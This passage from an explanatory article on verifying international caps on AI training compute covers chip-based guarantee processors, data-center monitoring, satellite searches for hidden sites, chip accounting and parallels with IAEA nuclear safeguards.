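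Once both sides trust the guarantee processors, applying the cap is fairly simple. The processors count operations across the cluster as the model trains. Under what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, the processors would produce a signed statement that a run had used, for example, 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips would stop at 10<sup>26</sup>.

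Under a ruleset-based agreement, in which the chips themselves enforce the cap, a government that changed its mind could not rewrite the rule alone, and the rule would still apply to a smuggled chip. But Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable. Suppose one state secretly finds a way to unlock its chips and starts a forbidden training run. If the chips only report, its rival can respond in kind as soon as it finds out. If the chips enforce the cap, the rival's own chips will hold it back until it can unlock them too. Aarne and Petrie concede that the risk of such a one-sided failure could make ruleset-based agreements unacceptable to many important states.

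In one model of whether states would stay in an agreement, each can keep the current balance of power or break the agreement first and race for dominance, with some risk of a catastrophe that harms both sides. A perceived catastrophe risk of about 10 percent could be enough to keep both states in the agreement if winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the current balance and the first to defect has a 75 percent chance of winning.

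A simplified version gives a similar answer. Let the current balance be worth 1, winning 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe 0. If the race carries a probability *c* of catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth:

0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − *c*) = 1.125 × (1 − *c*)

This is less than 1 if *c* is above about 11 percent. But if a government thinks winning is worth twice the current balance, *c* has to exceed 33 percent. The agreement's stability therefore depends heavily on how much each government values winning, which its rival can only guess.

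Rules about a model's safety are harder for a chip to apply than a cap on operations. For safety rules, Aarne and Petrie suggest that states share signed test results and judge them outside the chip.

### Chips that cannot take part

Chips already in use have no guarantee processor. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The world now has about 20 million frontier AI chips. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records. States would recall and refit some of the older chips, and inspectors would check that nobody was assembling the rest into large clusters. Gaming chips would probably be exempt, because a state or company that bought enough of them to matter would attract attention.

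A state outside the agreement could make chips without the feature, and inspectors would have no right to enter its factories. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, so members of the agreement could refuse to sell equipment to the outside state. The two also suggest deliberately spreading the supply chain so that no bloc could make the chips alone. But China is investing heavily to end its dependence on foreign suppliers, so this leverage may shrink.

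### Monitoring a declared data center

Facility-based controls leave the chips unchanged and place the verification equipment in the building. Each state declares its large data centers, the chips in them and the large training runs carried out there. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, outlines one such scheme. States would install narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in data centers and set up a separate data center that both sides have verified, where they could check sensitive information without revealing it.

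Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of monitoring equipment. Network taps record samples of the data that machines send one another. Physical sensors measure signs of activity such as power draw and temperature. Both states would use the same simple, published designs and scan the devices for hidden parts before installing them. The devices could stay off the internet, so they could not easily send secrets out or receive a command to sabotage the site. Seals and random inspections would show whether the host had opened the devices.

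Network taps work with chips that the verifier does not trust. The strongest taps would sit close to each AI chip, much like FlexHEG's guarantee processor, which Baker and colleagues classify as an "off-chip" device. A device placed there is still a chip-bound control because it moves with the chip, unlike a tap on a building's network.

Suppose a state declares a training run of 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It provides the training code, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals. The verifier chooses random stretches of the run, repeats the calculations and checks that they lead from one saved copy to the next. It does this on a "trusted cluster" to protect the model. The verifier supplies and secures the computers, while the declaring state guards the room they are in and lets out only a short answer, such as yes or no.

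Repeating parts of a training run can fail to expose a false report. If the state actually used 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and hid the extra training between two saved copies, a small random sample would probably miss the hidden part. Baker and colleagues also warn that a state might be able to fake results. Power sensors provide a separate check. At 40 percent of their top speed, 100,000 H100s would need about 35 days to do the extra work, and the state would have to explain what those chips had been doing.

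The sensors' accuracy limits how low a cap the verifier can check. If the sensors leave 5 percent of the work at that site unexplained, that is as much work as 5,000 chips could do. In a year, 5,000 H100s could do about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is below the example cap but six times a cap of 10<sup>25</sup>. At ten such sites, the total unexplained work would exceed the example cap too, although the state would have to combine it into one training run across all ten.

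Network taps could be more precise, but Baker and colleagues estimate that one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. It would therefore have to keep only samples or analyze the data immediately. Nobody has worked out how to show from such data that a cluster ran only the declared work.

Governments may also object to inspections as intrusive. A list of data centers would help an enemy choose targets, although the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Information about the work done inside the data centers is more sensitive because it includes the models themselves. As in nuclear arms control, the host country's representatives could accompany inspectors throughout a visit.

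### Looking for undeclared data centers

Equipment in declared buildings cannot detect secret sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detecting secret sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the cap gets lower, because smaller sites could then exceed the cap.

They conclude that satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 H100s may use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In one test they cite, software that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four that were smaller.

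A state that violates the cap would try to hide the site, for example underground or inside a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten say verifiers could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The table shows how long hidden chips running at 40 percent of their top speed would take to reach different caps.

| Hidden H100s | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>27</sup> operations |
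|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |

Under a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 months to break the agreement, which gives the verifier time to find the site by other means. A site with 100,000 needs only 29 days. Under a cap of 10<sup>24</sup>, the smaller site could break the agreement in three days. A stricter cap covers more of the models that might be dangerous, but it is much harder to verify. Newer chips would shorten these times.

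A state could also spread one training run over several small sites. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) using computers on different continents. It is unclear whether this method can match the largest training runs, but it weakens any check that relies on spotting a huge building.

People may reveal what satellites miss. Baker and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. A secret project would also need people to build the site and move the chips. These methods need relatively little preparation, but they depend on somebody talking, and a government could choose a small, loyal team. The team could shrink further as AI systems take over the engineering.

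Once the verifier suspects a site, someone has to inspect it, which requires the host state's consent. An agreement could treat a refusal as evidence of a violation, which Baker and colleagues say is the practice in nuclear non-proliferation.

Many chips belonging to American and Chinese companies are in other countries. If Malaysia did not join the agreement, for example, neither side could inspect data centers there, and a Malaysian operator could rent computing power to whichever side wanted to break the cap. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep the chips in cooperative countries. They also propose requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, so that failing to report one would suggest involvement in it.

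### Accounting for every chip

Both routes depend on knowing how many chips exist and where they went. If the chips themselves enforce the cap, verifiers must know how many chips lack the feature and who holds the ones that have it, so that they can inspect those for tampering. If inspectors monitor buildings, they must know whether the declared buildings contain all the chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on verification also starts with tracking where chips are, then covers how to check that the tracked chips are not doing large-scale training.

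The basic calculation is:

missing chips = chips made − chips verifiably destroyed − chips found at declared sites

Even a small percentage error can miss a dangerous number of chips. If verifiers accounted for 99 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, about 200,000 would still be missing. If one state had them all and they were as fast as H100s, it could carry out 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two weeks. Public information is much less complete than that. Koopmanschap and Barten think on the order of a million chips would remain untraced after further research, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

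New chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. TSMC dominates fabrication and packaging, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, no new chips could reach hidden sites, so inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. If they could not track a factory's output, the parties could halt production there.

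A state could still falsely claim that chips had broken or disappeared. At the American supercomputing center's annual failure rate of 0.45 percent, a country with 10 million chips would lose about 45,000 a year. If those chips secretly still worked and performed like H100s, they could reach the example cap in a little over two months. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

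For other losses, one proposal is for the parties to refuse to renew the missing chips' operating licenses. A government would then gain little by pretending to lose chips, unless it could defeat the license check.

Giving a rival a say over licenses brings back the fear of coercion. Baker and colleagues describe a way to reduce this fear. A state would use a small set of its own chips to approve licenses for all the others, and the verifier would monitor every message to and from that set. The verifier could see which chips were still in use but could not shut any of them down.

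### What carries over from nuclear safeguards

Many of these proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Ansari compares a chip registry to the agency's accounting for uranium and plutonium. Both inventories start at a few expensive facilities, and inspectors can check the records against what they find.

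The IAEA's methods for monitoring buildings also carry over well to data centers. The agency uses cameras that show signs of tampering, and its inspectors visit facilities during construction to look for hidden rooms or pipes. Inspectors could check a new data center for hidden server rooms in the same way. Ansari would also adopt the standard that tampering should leave evidence, because no hardware can resist every attack by a state.

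Border sensors can detect the radiation from nuclear material, but AI chips emit nothing comparable, so they are harder to find. Ansari treats power monitoring as a rough equivalent of the IAEA's environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear work. But power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulations or other heavy computing.

An inventory check can reveal that a state has diverted plutonium, but it would not reveal a forbidden training run on a declared cluster, because every chip would still be in its rack. The finished model is a set of files that the state can copy and move elsewhere, so shutting down the cluster afterwards does not undo the violation. Verifying an AI agreement would therefore require detecting training while it is happening or keeping records that would reveal it later.

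The IAEA needs the consent of its member states and cannot force a country to comply. It reports serious cases to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response. It has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Ansari adds that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has gaps.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The same right would be useful in an AI agreement if satellite images or a whistleblower pointed to an undeclared data center.

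### Which checks could be ready first

None of the main studies relies on a single verification method. Baker and colleagues propose six layers: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to verify an entire agreement largely on its own, so that if one fails, the others can still do so.

| Study | How it ranks or combines the routes | Time estimate |
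|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | The methods that rely on people come first. Devices added to existing data centers need less replacement of chips than built-in features, which could eventually be the most precise. | Methods that rely on people could start on short notice. The technical layers need substantial research first. |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Inspectors, cameras, sensors and chip features work together in monitored sites, and tracking keeps new chips inside them. Finding hidden sites is the weakest part. | None |
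| Ansari | Domestic rules come first, then bilateral controls, then a treaty with many members. | Physical inspection and basic power monitoring are possible now. The hardware for a multilateral treaty needs 6 to 8 years or more. |
| *Verification for International AI Governance* | States install monitoring hardware in data centers and share a verified one. | Within a few years, with serious effort |

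The two time estimates differ mostly because they cover different work. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates how soon states could verify rules for data centers, and some agreements could use existing hardware. Ansari's estimate includes up to four years to develop new chip features and another four for chips with those features to become widespread.

Ansari worries that the hardware could arrive too late. Countries can impose features on new chips only while a few companies dominate manufacturing, and Ansari estimates that this window could close between about 2032 and 2036. If work started in 2027 and took six to eight years with no delays, the features would be widespread between 2033 and 2035, which is after the earliest date the window could close.

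Rival states that wanted an agreement sooner would have to start with controls tied to facilities. They could declare their large data centers, admit inspectors, meter the power and protect whistleblowers while engineers developed better equipment. These measures could make it risky to exceed a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a declared data center. They would offer much less assurance against a government that had hidden 50,000 chips before signing, since those chips could reach the cap in about two months.
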